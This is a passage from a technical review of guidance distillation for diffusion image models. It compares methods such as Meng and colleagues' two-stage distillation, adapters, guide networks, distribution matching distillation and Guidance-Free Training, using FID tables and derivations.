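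For each training example, the program draws a real image $x$ with its condition $c$, a time $t$, Gaussian noise and a guidance scale $s$. It mixes image and noise into $x_t$, as in ordinary diffusion training. It then runs the teacher on $x_t$ with and without the condition, combines the two predictions, and runs the student once on the same $x_t$. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,t,\epsilon,s}\Big[\,\omega(t)\,\big\lVert \hat{x}_\eta(x_t, c, s) - \hat{x}^{s}(x_t, c) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

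where $\eta$ stands for the student's weights and $\omega(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. If $\omega(t) = \alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, this is the squared error in the predicted noise.

Training uses the real image only to produce a realistic noisy input. The student's target is the teacher's output, which $x_t$, $t$, $c$ and $s$ determine completely, so a large enough student could in principle match it exactly. An ordinary diffusion loss, in contrast, can't reach zero, because many clean images fit the same noisy one.

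The student receives $s$ as a Fourier embedding, a vector of sines and cosines of $s$ at several frequencies, so that small changes in $s$ produce distinct inputs. The embedding enters the network in much the same way as the time $t$. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's conditional model, apart from the new weights that process the embedding. It already predicts roughly $\hat{x}^{c}$ for every $s$, so it only has to learn the offset $s(\hat{x}^{c} - \hat{x}^{u})$.

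Meng and colleagues drew $s$ uniformly from a fixed range. They used 0 to 4 for pixel-space models, after finding that other ranges worked about as well. They used 0 to 14 for a latent model on ImageNet at 256×256, and 2 to 14 for Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion range excludes $s=0$, so that student is never trained to make unguided predictions. Stage one for Stable Diffusion took only 3,000 updates, with 512 images each.

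### What a perfect student reproduces

Meng and colleagues don't spell out the following argument, but it follows directly from their loss. A squared error against a fixed target is zero only where prediction and target agree. Gaussian noise can carry any image to any point, however improbable, so at every $t>0$ the training inputs cover the whole space. A student with zero loss therefore agrees with its teacher everywhere, and its noise prediction is

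$$\epsilon_\eta(x_t, c, s) = (1+s)\,\epsilon^{c} - s\,\epsilon^{u} = -\sigma_t \Big[(1+s)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - s\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big]$$

The second equality holds if the teacher's own predictions are exact. If they aren't, the student copies the errors too.

A diffusion sampler uses the network only through these predictions. If the student matched the guided teacher's predictions perfectly, a deterministic sampler starting from the same noise would follow the same path to the same image with either model, and a stochastic sampler would give the same distribution. In the Gaussian example, the student would therefore miss the tilted target by exactly as much as the teacher does.

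### Halving the number of steps

After stage one, the student still needs as many steps as the teacher. Stage two applies an existing technique, progressive distillation, to a deterministic sampler called DDIM. A DDIM step takes the predicted clean image, works out the noise that $x_t$ must then contain, and mixes the two again at a lower noise level $t'$:

$$x_{t'} = \alpha_{t'}\,\hat{x} + \sigma_{t'}\,\frac{x_t - \alpha_t \hat{x}}{\sigma_t}$$

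The stage-one student now becomes the teacher, and a copy of it becomes the new student. The teacher takes two DDIM steps, from $t$ through $t'$ to $t''$. The new student should get there in one, so its target is the clean-image prediction that would take $x_t$ straight to $x_{t''}$:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x_{t''} - (\sigma_{t''}/\sigma_t)\,x_t}{\alpha_{t''} - (\sigma_{t''}/\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}$$

Once training ends, the student becomes the next teacher and the procedure repeats. For the pixel models, Meng and colleagues started from 1,024 steps and halved the number ten times, down to one. Each halving took 50,000 updates, except those producing the two- and one-step students, which took 100,000 each.

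Besides its own saving, stage one made it possible to reduce the steps with much less loss of quality. Meng and colleagues also tried reducing the steps while keeping separate conditional and unconditional predictions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, that approach gave an FID of 42.02 at $s=0$ with 16 steps and 20.14 with 256. The single-network student reached 2.78 with 16 steps.

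The paper tabulates image quality only after stage two. The following table compares the FID of the 1,024-step guided teacher and the 16-step student, both sampled deterministically.

| s | ImageNet 64×64, teacher | ImageNet 64×64, student | CIFAR-10, teacher | CIFAR-10, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| 0.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 3.65 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 7.80 | 7.97 |
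| 2 | 17.97 | 19.25 | 13.60 | 14.80 |
| 4 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 21.28 | 26.01 |

At $s=0.3$ on ImageNet, the student's FID was 2.05 with eight steps, 2.17 with four, 5.05 with two and 14.85 with one. Meng and colleagues report a 256-fold speed-up for this dataset, from 2,048 network evaluations to eight. Removing guidance accounts for only a factor of two, and the speed-up is so large partly because the baseline teacher uses 1,024 steps. With 64 steps, or 128 evaluations, the teacher already had an FID of 2.80 at the same scale. The eight-step student is 16 times faster than this 64-step teacher and has a slightly lower FID.

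For the latent model on ImageNet at 256×256, the student with two steps had an FID comparable to the teacher's with 16, again using 16 times fewer network evaluations. Results for Stable Diffusion were more mixed. At 512×512 and $s=8$, the student with four steps had a much better FID than DPM-Solver++, a fast sampler that needs no extra training (26.0 against 34.1). With eight steps, DPM-Solver++ had the better FID (25.6 against 26.9), though it evaluates the network twice per step. It also had the better CLIP score, which uses a pretrained image-text network to measure how well an image fits its prompt.

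### Why strong guidance is harder to copy

Up to $s=1$, the 16-step student's FID is close to the teacher's or better. At higher scales its FID is worse than the teacher's on both datasets, and on ImageNet at $s=4$ its IS is also worse, at 204.13 compared with the teacher's 224.74. Meng and colleagues don't explain this. Sharing one network among all scales doesn't seem to be the main reason, because students they trained for $s=4$ alone also had worse FIDs than the teacher, at 27.40 on ImageNet and 25.11 on CIFAR-10.

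FID is a poor measure of how faithfully a student copies its teacher, because it compares each model's samples with real images rather than with the other model's samples. The one-step ImageNet student had an FID of 18.72 at $s=4$, better than the teacher's 23.94, but its IS was only 157. Strong guidance raises FID by reducing variety, so a student that reproduces the guidance too weakly can have a lower FID than its teacher.

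One source of difficulty may be that the guidance scale $s$ multiplies the student's errors (the calculations in this and the next paragraph are original). Suppose the student's estimate of the difference $\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{u}$ is off by $\delta$. Its guided prediction is then off by $s\delta$, and the squared error is $s^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$, which is 16 times larger at $s=4$ than at $s=1$. If $\delta$ is the same at all scales and $s$ is uniform between 0 and 4, scales above 2 contribute seven eighths of the loss, and those below 1 contribute one sixty-fourth. Training therefore already puts most of its weight on strong guidance, so the gap can't be explained by too little weight there.

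Guidance also amplifies the teacher's errors. If the teacher's conditional prediction is off by $e^{c}$ and its unconditional prediction by $e^{u}$, the student's target is off by $(1+s)e^{c} - s e^{u}$. If the two errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the target's error is $(1+s)^2 + s^2$ times that of either one, a factor of 5 at $s=1$ and 41 at $s=4$. A real teacher's two errors are probably positively correlated, which makes the factor smaller, but the student still has to fit a function that becomes more irregular as $s$ grows. A student with too little capacity will tend to smooth this function, which may remove some of the teacher's mistakes but also some of the guidance. If it learns only a fraction $k$ of the guidance offset, it behaves like its teacher at scale $ks$.

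The training inputs may also be a problem. In both stages they are noised real images, but strong guidance can push samples well outside the region where such images lie, as Chidambaram and colleagues showed. The student has few training examples there, and an error at one step changes the input to the next. Stage two probably adds more errors, because sampling paths become more complex as the scale rises. The table can't separate these causes, since every student in it went through both stages.

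### Measuring the first stage alone

Chen and colleagues later tested the distillation loss without reducing the number of sampling steps, as a comparison for their own method, GFT. They fine-tuned DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet at 256×256 for 28 epochs, 2% of its original training. With 50 steps of DPM-Solver++, the student and the teacher with CFG both had an FID of 2.11.

Chen and colleagues did the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 70,000 updates on 18 million captioned images. On 30,000 prompts from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the student had an FID of 8.16. The original model had an FID of 7.87 with CFG and 22.55 without, so distillation kept about 98% of the improvement. They were proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to overstate how well this one worked.

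These numbers don't show whether student and teacher agree at every scale, particularly at high ones. Chen and colleagues report training scales of 1 to 5 for DiT and 1 to 14 for Stable Diffusion. They presumably count 1 as no guidance, since DiT's best FID lies well below $s=1$, so the ranges in $s$ would be 0 to 4 and 0 to 13. They also plotted FID against CLIP score at varying scales on Stable Diffusion, and GFT had better CLIP scores than distillation. This could be because the distilled student reproduces strong guidance too weakly, but other explanations are possible.

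Each distillation update requires three forward passes, two by the teacher and one by the student, and both networks must fit in memory. Chen and colleagues found that distillation took 1.19 times as long to train as GFT and used 1.15 times as much memory.

We can roughly estimate how many images a distilled model must generate to save more compute than its training used. The backward pass that computes the weight changes takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each training image takes about five evaluations. With a batch size of 256, the Stable Diffusion run used 18 million training images, or about 90 million evaluations. At 50 steps, the distilled model saves 50 evaluations per generated image, so it makes up for its training after about 1.8 million images. The first stage of Meng and colleagues used 3,000 updates and would need only about 150,000 images. A popular image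 generator soon produces more than either number, but a research group that needs a few thousand samples would use more compute on distillation than it saved.

### Distilled models in use

The best-known example is FLUX.1 [dev], a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs, its developer, says on the model's page that it used guidance distillation to make the model more efficient. NVIDIA gives the release date as August 1, 2024. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article on the launch, FLUX.1 [dev] is distilled from FLUX.1 pro, which the company offers only as a paid service, so the public can download the student's weights but not the teacher's.

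FLUX.1 [dev] is a rectified flow model whose network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the image to the noise. Given $x_t$, the velocity, noise and clean image are linear functions of one another, so the distillation loss works whichever one the network predicts.

*Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilled models were still spreading in 2026. It also notes that a distilled model outputs only the combined conditional and unconditional predictions, which is a drawback because many techniques for improving a trained model's images adjust how the sampler combines the two.

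Negative prompts run into the same problem. Many image generators let the user describe what a picture should not contain. The sampler puts this description $n$ in place of the null token, so that guidance pushes away from it:

$$\epsilon^{c} + s\,(\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{n})$$

The student has inputs for $c$ and $s$ but none for $n$. A user could run it once with each prompt and extrapolate with a new scale $r$, at the cost of a second evaluation. Both predictions already contain guidance, however, so the result is

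$$(1+s)\Big[(1+r)\,\epsilon^{c} - r\,\epsilon^{n}\Big] - s\,\epsilon^{u}$$

The bracketed term is the prediction the user wanted. The student multiplies it by $1+s$ and then moves away from the unconditional prediction. Setting $s=0$ removes both effects, but this works only if the training range included 0, which it didn't for the Stable Diffusion student of Meng and colleagues.

A developer could avoid this loss of control by including some examples with null tokens in the distillation data, which would preserve the unconditional prediction (this derivation, like the previous formula, is original). When the condition is the null token, the teacher's two predictions coincide, so the guided prediction equals $\epsilon^{u}$ at every scale. The user could then recover the plain conditional prediction, $(\epsilon^{s} + s\,\epsilon^{u})/(1+s)$, with two evaluations. One reason to leave null tokens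 out is that, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with GFT, they stopped dropping prompts at random because stopping improved the CLIP score.

### Recovering the direction of guidance

Zhou and colleagues propose a workaround, Reflective Flow Sampling, that requires no training. It changes the text embedding, the set of vectors that represents the prompt inside the model, and observes how the model's predictions respond. With $e_{\text{text}}$ for the embedding of the prompt and $e_{\text{null}}$ for that of an empty prompt, the input is

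$$e(a, m) = e_{\text{text}} + a\,\big(m\,e_{\text{text}} + (1-m)\,e_{\text{null}}\big)$$

Larger values of $a$ and $m$ give the prompt more weight. From the current latent $x_t$, the sampler takes one or two denoising steps with a high-weight embedding, then the same number of steps back towards more noise with a low-weight embedding. It would return almost to $x_t$ if the embeddings were the same, but because they differ, it reaches another latent, $x_t'$. The sampler then shifts $x_t$ along the line through these two points, usually by half the distance between them, and takes a normal step.

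Zhou and colleagues prove that, to first order, the displacement is proportional to $\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$. By Bayes' rule this is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, the same direction that CFG adds. The proof relies on the network responding almost linearly to small changes in the embedding. Substituting the formula above also shows that the high- and low-weight embeddings differ by

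$$(a_{\text{high}} m_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}} m_{\text{low}})(e_{\text{text}} - e_{\text{null}}) + (a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})\,e_{\text{null}}$$

The coefficient in the theorem accounts for only the first term, so the result is a good approximation only if the second term has little effect on the prediction.

On FLUX.1 [dev] with 50 steps, the method raised the average ImageReward score, which predicts human ratings, from 97.47 to 100.90 on one set of prompts and from 99.73 to 106.21 on another. Z-Sampling, the only rival method that Zhou and colleagues could apply to FLUX, scored 99.89 and 100.27. Z-Sampling also steps forwards and backwards, but it uses two guidance scales instead of two embeddings. The gains on other measures were smaller, and all the scores come from automatic raters.

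With one step out and one step back, the sampler evaluates the network three times per step, or 150 times per image. Ordinary CFG on an undistilled model would need 100 evaluations, so using the method at every step more than cancels the saving from distillation. Zhou and colleagues report that their method also beats standard sampling of the distilled model when both take the same time, which suggests that the extra evaluations help more than additional steps would.

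### Distilling guidance for text

The distillation loss also works for outputs other than images. *ViLFlow* (Zhai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. The model starts from noise and denoises the embeddings of all the words in parallel, and a decoder then converts them into text. Here the picture is the condition, so the teacher makes one prediction with the image features and one with those features set to zero. Both predictions use the question, so guidance strengthens only the influence of the picture.

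Their student also trains on the reference texts. With $v$ for predicted velocities, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ for the ordinary loss on these texts and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\eta - \big(v^{c} + s\,(v^{c} - v^{u})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

This mixture changes what a perfect student would learn, by a calculation that is also original to this report. If the teacher is exact, the first term alone is smallest at $v_\eta = v^{c}$ and the second at the guided velocity, so their weighted sum is smallest at the weighted average, $v^{c} + \lambda s\,(v^{c} - v^{u})$. The student therefore learns guidance at scale $\lambda s$, even though it receives $s$ as input.

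Zhai and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint with and without the guided target, using the same data and number of updates. On COCO captions, the guided target raised CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, from 92.05 to 96.97. These scores are averages over three sampling seeds, with standard deviations below 0.4, but they might vary more across repeated training runs. The result suggests that guidance is a useful training signal for captions. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the student with a two-pass guided sampler, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's quality the student kept.

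## Can guidance be distilled into a small add-on, or together with fewer steps?

Full distillation changes every weight in the network, so it requires training and storing a second model as large as the first. Some later methods keep the original network unchanged and train a few extra layers to supply the guidance. Others retrain the whole network to remove most of the sampling steps along with the second pass that guidance needs, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from guidance.

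### Adapters on a frozen model

Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, attach small trainable layers, known as adapters, to a diffusion model whose own weights stay fixed. In DiT, an adapter follows the self-attention layer of every transformer block. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the adapters sit beside the cross-attention layers, the only place where these networks read the prompt. If the original layer computes $f(Z, t, c)$ from image features $Z$, the extended layer computes

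$$f(Z, t, c) + g_\psi(Z, s, t, c)$$

and training changes only the adapter's weights $\psi$. The loss is the usual squared difference from the guided prediction.

The adapter that worked best for DiT adds the embeddings of the guidance scale, time and class and passes the sum through a small network. The result doesn't depend on the image, so at a given step the adapter shifts the features at every position by the same vector. The guidance offset $\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{u}$ does depend on the image, so the later frozen layers must turn this uniform shift into an image-specific correction. The text-to-image models did better with an adapter that also reads the image features. The DiT adapters have 16 million weights in total, compared with 676 million in DiT itself.

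### Training on the states that guidance visits

Meng and colleagues trained their student on real images with noise added, but a guided sampler passes through different states. Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example illustrates the mismatch (applying it to training states is this report's own calculation). At $s=2$ and noise variance $t=1$, noised conditional data have variance 2, while the states of the deterministic guided sampler have variance 0.89. At $t=0$, the variances are 1 and 0.25. Much of the training on noised data is therefore on states that the sampler rarely reaches.

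Before training, Jensen and Sadat run the guided teacher and save each state on its path to disk, together with the time, condition, scale and guided prediction. They then train the adapters on these records, so they need no real images. For DiT, they generate four trajectories per ImageNet class, with $s$ between 0 and 5. For each text-to-image model, they use only 500 captions with one trajectory each, and $s$ between 0 and 11.

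| Model | Method | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | No guidance | 12.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DiT | CFG | 5.30 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| DiT | Full distillation | 5.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiT | Adapters, noised real images | 5.54 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| DiT | Adapters, guided trajectories | 5.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | No guidance | 49.94 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CFG | 20.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
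| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Adapters, guided trajectories | 21.09 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| SDXL | No guidance | 60.30 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | CFG | 22.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| SDXL | Adapters, guided trajectories | 22.98 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The DiT scores come from 10,000 images, so they aren't comparable with the FID of 2.27 that Peebles and Xie reported. On both versions of Stable Diffusion, the adapters kept more than 99% of the improvement in FID.

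The claim that adapters beat CFG on DiT is weaker. Jensen and Sadat chose the adapter's type, size and initialisation by the same FID they report, and the alternatives they rejected scored between 5.22 and 5.54. The adapters' lead of 0.27 over CFG is no larger than the differences between these variants. Changing the training states lowered FID by 0.51, which is more convincing, though this result also comes from only one model. If full distillation used noised real images, as in the original method, this change also explains most of the adapters' lead over it.

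Jensen and Sadat ran each method at the scale that gave it the best FID, so the table doesn't show whether student and teacher agree at the same $s$. The adapters seem to guide a little too weakly. On DiT they have lower precision and higher recall than CFG, and their FID changes more slowly as the scale rises, as would happen if the student had learned only part of the guidance offset.

Training adapters takes much less compute and memory than full distillation. The SDXL adapters took 20,000 updates with one example each, on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Full distillation of SDXL didn't fit on that card, and for DiT it was about 4.5 times slower per update. If each of the 500 stored trajectories has 50 steps, generating them takes 50,000 network evaluations, and training takes at most 60,000 more. The adapters then save 50 evaluations per image, so this report estimates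 that they save as many evaluations as they required after about 2,200 images. The same calculation gave 150,000 images for the first stage of Meng and colleagues' method, so adapters could be worthwhile even for a small research project.

Stored trajectories don't completely remove the mismatch, because they contain the teacher's states, while at inference the student moves through its own. If the student makes an error early, it reaches a state the teacher never visited, and the trajectories contain no example of how to recover.

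### A separate guide network

*Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* also freezes the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but trains a separate guide network. This network takes the scale, time and text embedding as input and adds its outputs to the features in the second half of the base model. The larger version, which also takes the noisy image as input, has 361 million weights, 42% as many as the base model. The tiny version, which doesn't, has 8 million, or about 1%. One step with the tiny version takes 51% of the computation of a CFG step, compared with 67% for the larger one.

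The training inputs are noised real images, with $s$ between 2 and 9. After this stage, progressive distillation halves the number of steps several times, still changing only the guide network. The table gives the FID on 10,000 COCO prompts.

| s | Large, 50 steps | Tiny, 50 steps | Large, 8 steps | Tiny, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.05 | 52.27 | 109.53 | 119.18 |
| 4 | 24.00 | 32.27 | 59.91 | 75.26 |
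| 6 | 18.47 | 28.90 | 34.15 | 50.11 |
| 8 | 18.19 | 19.74 | 29.53 | 36.22 |

At $s=8$ with 50 steps, the tiny network does nearly as well as one 44 times its size. With eight steps, the tiny network falls well behind, but one trained for $s=8$ alone reached 23.97, better than the large network trained for all scales. Adding guidance at a strong scale therefore seems to need very little capacity, while taking long steps at many different scales needs much more.

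The poor results at low scales are odd because FID under ordinary CFG is usually best there. The paper attributes them to the guide network adding little when $s$ is small. But the result should then approach that of the unguided model, for which Chen and colleagues measured an FID of 22.55. The guide networks do far worse than that at $s=2$, so weak guidance can't be the whole reason, even allowing for differences in evaluation.

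The comparison with the teacher is also doubtful. The paper reports an FID of 21 for the teacher at $s=8$, worse than both guide networks with 50 steps. But at $s=2$ it reports a lower CLIP score for the teacher with 50 steps (25) than with eight (27.64), which suggests that the numbers come from different evaluations. A user study gives better evidence. Participants preferred the teacher's images to the large guide network's in 1,005 of 1,806 votes, or 56%. The paper interprets this as no strong preference. The margin is small, but it is almost five standard errors from an even split if the votes were independent, so the teacher's images were probably slightly better.

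### Do add-ons work on other versions of the model?

Users often fine-tune a public model to a particular style, and with full distillation they would have to distil each fine-tuned version again. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* tests its guide network, without further training, on three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for watercolours, realistic pictures and 3D cartoons. It reports image quality comparable to CFG at $s=8$ with 50 steps.

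Jensen and Sadat combined their SDXL adapters with IP-Adapter, which lets a user supply a picture as a prompt, and ControlNet, which makes the image follow a given structure such as an outline. Their evidence is a set of sample images, which look good but don't show how much quality is lost.

Transfer should work for modest changes to the base model. The add-on has learned to produce the difference between the base model's conditional and unconditional predictions, and fine-tuning for a style may change both predictions in much the same way, leaving their difference almost intact. A version that has learned new subjects, or a different use of prompts, would need a different correction, which the add-on has no information about. The published tests don't cover such versions.

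### Guidance through the text embedding

*TeEFusion* (2025) distils guidance by blending text embeddings. The simplest form of the idea is to exaggerate the prompt before it enters the network. If the network's prediction were a linear function of the embedding, CFG would need no distillation at all, because

$$\epsilon\big(x_t,\; e_{\text{text}} + s\,(e_{\text{text}} - e_{\text{null}})\big) = \epsilon^{c} + s\,(\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{u})$$

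(This identity illustrates the idea and is not taken from the paper.) Real networks are not linear in the embedding, and at large $s$ the blended embedding lies far from any they were trained on. They therefore need further training to handle such inputs. Reflective Flow Sampling relies on the same near-linearity, but only for small changes, so it needs no training.

### Choosing a scale for a few-step generator

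A few-step generator can take the guidance scale as an input, like the student of Meng and colleagues, or work at one fixed scale. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* trains a fixed-scale generator, partly on pairs of noise and the image the guided teacher produces from it. A third option is to distil the unguided model and apply CFG to the student afterwards.

*Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* takes this last route because unguided sampling paths are simpler and the teacher needs only one evaluation per step during training. The student follows its own path from pure noise, and at every step the loss compares its position with the teacher's. The student can therefore learn to correct its earlier errors, which isn't possible with Jensen and Sadat's stored trajectories.

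The user can choose any scale at sampling time, but each step again needs two passes. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the student at $s=6.5$ had an FID of 42.9 with two steps (four evaluations) and 24.2 with four steps (eight evaluations). With the same numbers of evaluations, the student of Meng and colleagues scored 26.0 and 26.9, though at $s=8$. Guiding afterwards thus gave a much worse FID with four evaluations and a slightly better one with eight. Its CLIP scores were lower in both cases, 0.24 and 0.28 compared with 0.30.

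Guiding a few-step student is also not equivalent to distilling a guided sampler. CFG combines two directions at the current noise level and looks again after a small step. A one-step student predicts where the entire path ends, and extrapolating between two endpoints gives a different result. In the Gaussian example, a perfect one-step student for each prediction would multiply the starting noise by a constant. Guiding the two afterwards gives samples with variance

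$$\big((1+s) - s\sqrt{2}\,\big)^2$$

when sampling begins at very high noise (an original calculation). At $s=1$ this is 0.34, while the many-step guided sampler gives 0.50. At $s=2$ it is 0.03 instead of 0.25. Above $s \approx 2.4$ the expression in brackets becomes negative, so noise that should lead to a positive number leads to a negative one. More steps reduce the error, which may be why the student with two steps did so poorly.

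Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Driven Distillation*, combine a fixed scale with later adjustment. They train a few-step student on a teacher guided at one scale $s'$, but replace a share of the prompts with empty ones and leave those targets unguided. The student then has a guided conditional prediction $\epsilon_\eta^{c}$ and a plain unconditional one $\epsilon_\eta^{u}$. Their formula for another scale $s$ simplifies to

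$$\epsilon^{s} \approx \epsilon_\eta^{u} + \frac{1+s}{1+s'}\,\big(\epsilon_\eta^{c} - \epsilon_\eta^{u}\big)$$

With $s'=7$ and $s=3$, for example, the sampler goes halfway from the unconditional prediction to the conditional one. At $s=0$, the formula recovers the plain conditional prediction, as derived earlier for a student trained on null tokens. Wang, Guo and colleagues wanted this control because training at a high scale gave simpler images with too much contrast. Any scale other than $s'$ requires two evaluations, and the formula is only approximate for long steps, for the reason shown in the Gaussian example.

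### Does guidance itself make few-step generation possible?

*Decoupled DMD* (2025) makes the stronger claim that guidance is what turns a many-step model into a few-step generator. It studies distribution matching distillation (DMD), the method behind the one-step generator with a fixed guidance scale. During training, noise is added to an image from the generator, and two diffusion models estimate scores for the noisy image. One is the frozen teacher. The other, usually called the fake model, trains continuously on the generator's images, so it tracks the generator's current distribution $q$. The difference between the two scores shows how to change the image to make it more typical of the teacher and less typical of the generator.

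In theory both scores should be unguided. In practice, developers guide the teacher's score, because text-to-image results are poor otherwise. The update then splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log q_t(x_t \mid c)}_{\text{distribution matching}} \;+\; s\,\underbrace{\big(\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t)\big)}_{\text{guidance}}$$

*Decoupled DMD* tests each term alone. With only the guidance term, the generator soon made good images in a few steps, similar in content to those from the full method. As training continued, the colours became oversaturated, noise appeared, and training collapsed. With only distribution matching, the generator made fairly reasonable images in four steps, but they scored much lower on ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), another automatic predictor of human ratings. The paper concludes that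 guidance drives the conversion and distribution matching acts as a regulariser that keeps it stable.

A further experiment supports the second half of this conclusion. The researchers replaced distribution matching with a simple penalty that kept the mean and variance of each image close to those of real data. This prevented collapse in a four-step version of SDXL, but the images were worse than with distribution matching. A discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, also helped at first, but training collapsed after 4,000 updates.

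The ablation is less conclusive about whether the guidance term is what makes few-step generation possible. A generator trained by distribution matching alone learns to copy the unguided teacher, whose images are poor however many steps it takes. For SDXL, Jensen and Sadat measured an FID of 60.30 without guidance and 22.82 with it. Poor scores may therefore reflect a poor teacher rather than a failure to reduce the steps. A fairer test would apply distribution matching alone to a teacher that already has guidance built in. Still, it is striking that the guidance term works at all by itself, since it does not train the generator to resemble the teacher. The paper suggests that guidance makes the sampler's choices predictable, so that a generator can make them all at once, but it calls this explanation preliminary.

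The two terms can also be read together as distribution matching (the argument in this and the next paragraph is original). Their sum is the guided score minus the generator's score. It is zero when the generator's noised images follow the tilted density at that noise level, so guiding only the teacher is not in itself inconsistent. As with CFG, the difficulty is that the tilted densities at different noise levels don't all come from adding noise to a single distribution of clean images.

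In the Gaussian example at $s=2$, matching at zero noise requires a generator with variance 0.5. Matching at noise variance 1 requires a generator variance of 0.2, and matching at noise variance 2 requires zero, which makes every sample identical. The trained generator's variance is therefore a compromise that depends on how often training uses each noise level.

That choice matters in practice. In *Decoupled DMD*, guidance computed on very noisy images mostly changed composition and large areas of colour, while edges and texture required guidance on cleaner images. The researchers therefore restricted the guidance term to noise levels below the generator's current one, where the image is still undecided, and kept distribution matching at all levels. On Lumina-Image 2.0, this raised the score on the newer version of HPS from 10.34 to 11.59 with four steps. On SDXL, it lowered FID from 18.95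 to 17.80 and improved three of the four other measures. The number of steps stayed the same for each model, so these gains come from how training applies guidance.

### Varying the scale during distillation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-Flow*, published in July 2026, build on this split and let the strength of the guidance term depend on the student's noise level. In the notation used here, with $t=1$ for pure noise, their default setting is

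$$s(t) = s_{\max}\,\frac{t^2}{t^2 + (1-t)^2}, \qquad s_{\max} = 3$$

The guidance scale is 3 at pure noise, 1.5 halfway and 0.3 at $t=0.25$. The paper presents the formula as an optimum derived from information theory, but the proof assumes that guidance should be proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the image. A second rule chooses the noise level at which the teacher computes the guidance, keeping it closer to the student's current level when the conditional and unconditional predictions differ more.

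A two-step student of Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model, was tested on GenEval and DPG-Bench, two automatic tests of how well images follow their prompts.

| Method | Evaluations | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with CFG | 100 | 0.87 | 88.32 |
| ArcFlow, an earlier two-step method | 2 | 0.84 | 87.94 |
| IB-Flow, constant scale | 2 | 0.85 | 88.37 |
| IB-Flow, linear decay | 2 | 0.85 | 87.82 |
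| IB-Flow, cosine decay | 2 | 0.86 | 88.16 |
| IB-Flow, formula above | 2 | 0.86 | 88.67 |

The formula scores 0.30 points higher than a constant scale on DPG-Bench and 0.01 higher on GenEval. The other two decaying schedules scored below the constant one on DPG-Bench, so reducing guidance over time doesn't reliably help. The ranking of the schedules is uncertain because the differences are so small and no repeated training runs are reported. A two-step student also uses only two points on the curve, so it's hard to judge the curve's shape.

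The tests measure agreement with the prompt, so they would miss most of the distortion that guidance causes. Jiang and Ma found that the noisiest steps contribute most to the gap between guided samples and the tilted target, and IB-Flow guides most strongly at those steps. On a separate measure of variety, IB-Flow's student scored 0.180, slightly below the teacher's 0.194.

The student uses 50 times fewer evaluations than its teacher. Dropping the second pass accounts for a factor of two, and cutting 50 steps to two accounts for a factor of 25. Cutting the steps probably also accounts for most of the training compute. Each main run took about a day and a half on 32 data-centre GPUs, while Jensen and Sadat, who removed only the second pass, used a single consumer GPU.

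## How can a guided model be trained from data, without a guided teacher?

Distillation trains a guidance-free model to copy a guided one, so developers must first train an ordinary model. Guidance-Free Training (GFT), from Chen and colleagues, avoids this step because it can train a guidance-free model from random weights. It can also start from a pretrained model.

### The missing training data

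A diffusion model learns the score of its training distribution. It can learn the conditional score from labelled photographs and the unconditional score from the same photographs without labels. No collection of photographs follows the guided distribution, and generating one with a guided sampler again requires a guided model. Even training on perfect samples from the tilted target wouldn't reproduce CFG, because training adds noise to samples that are already tilted, while CFG applies the tilt after the noise is added.

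GFT instead fits the conditional prediction, which real images do determine. Written with $\beta = 1/(1+s)$, the rearranged guidance rule is

$$\epsilon^{c} = \beta\,\epsilon^{s} + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon^{u}$$

If the mixture on the right fits the labelled data and $\epsilon^{u}$ is correct, $\epsilon^{s}$ must be the guided prediction. The loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \beta\,\epsilon_\theta^{s}(x_t, c, \beta) + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon_\theta^{u}(x_t) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2$$

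The Gaussian example confirms the algebra. At $s=2$ and noise variance 1, the guided score is $-0.83x$, the unconditional score is $-0.33x$ and $\beta$ is one third. The mixture is $-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.83 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.33\right)x = -0.5x$, which is the conditional score.

### One training update

Chen and colleagues train a diffusion model as follows:

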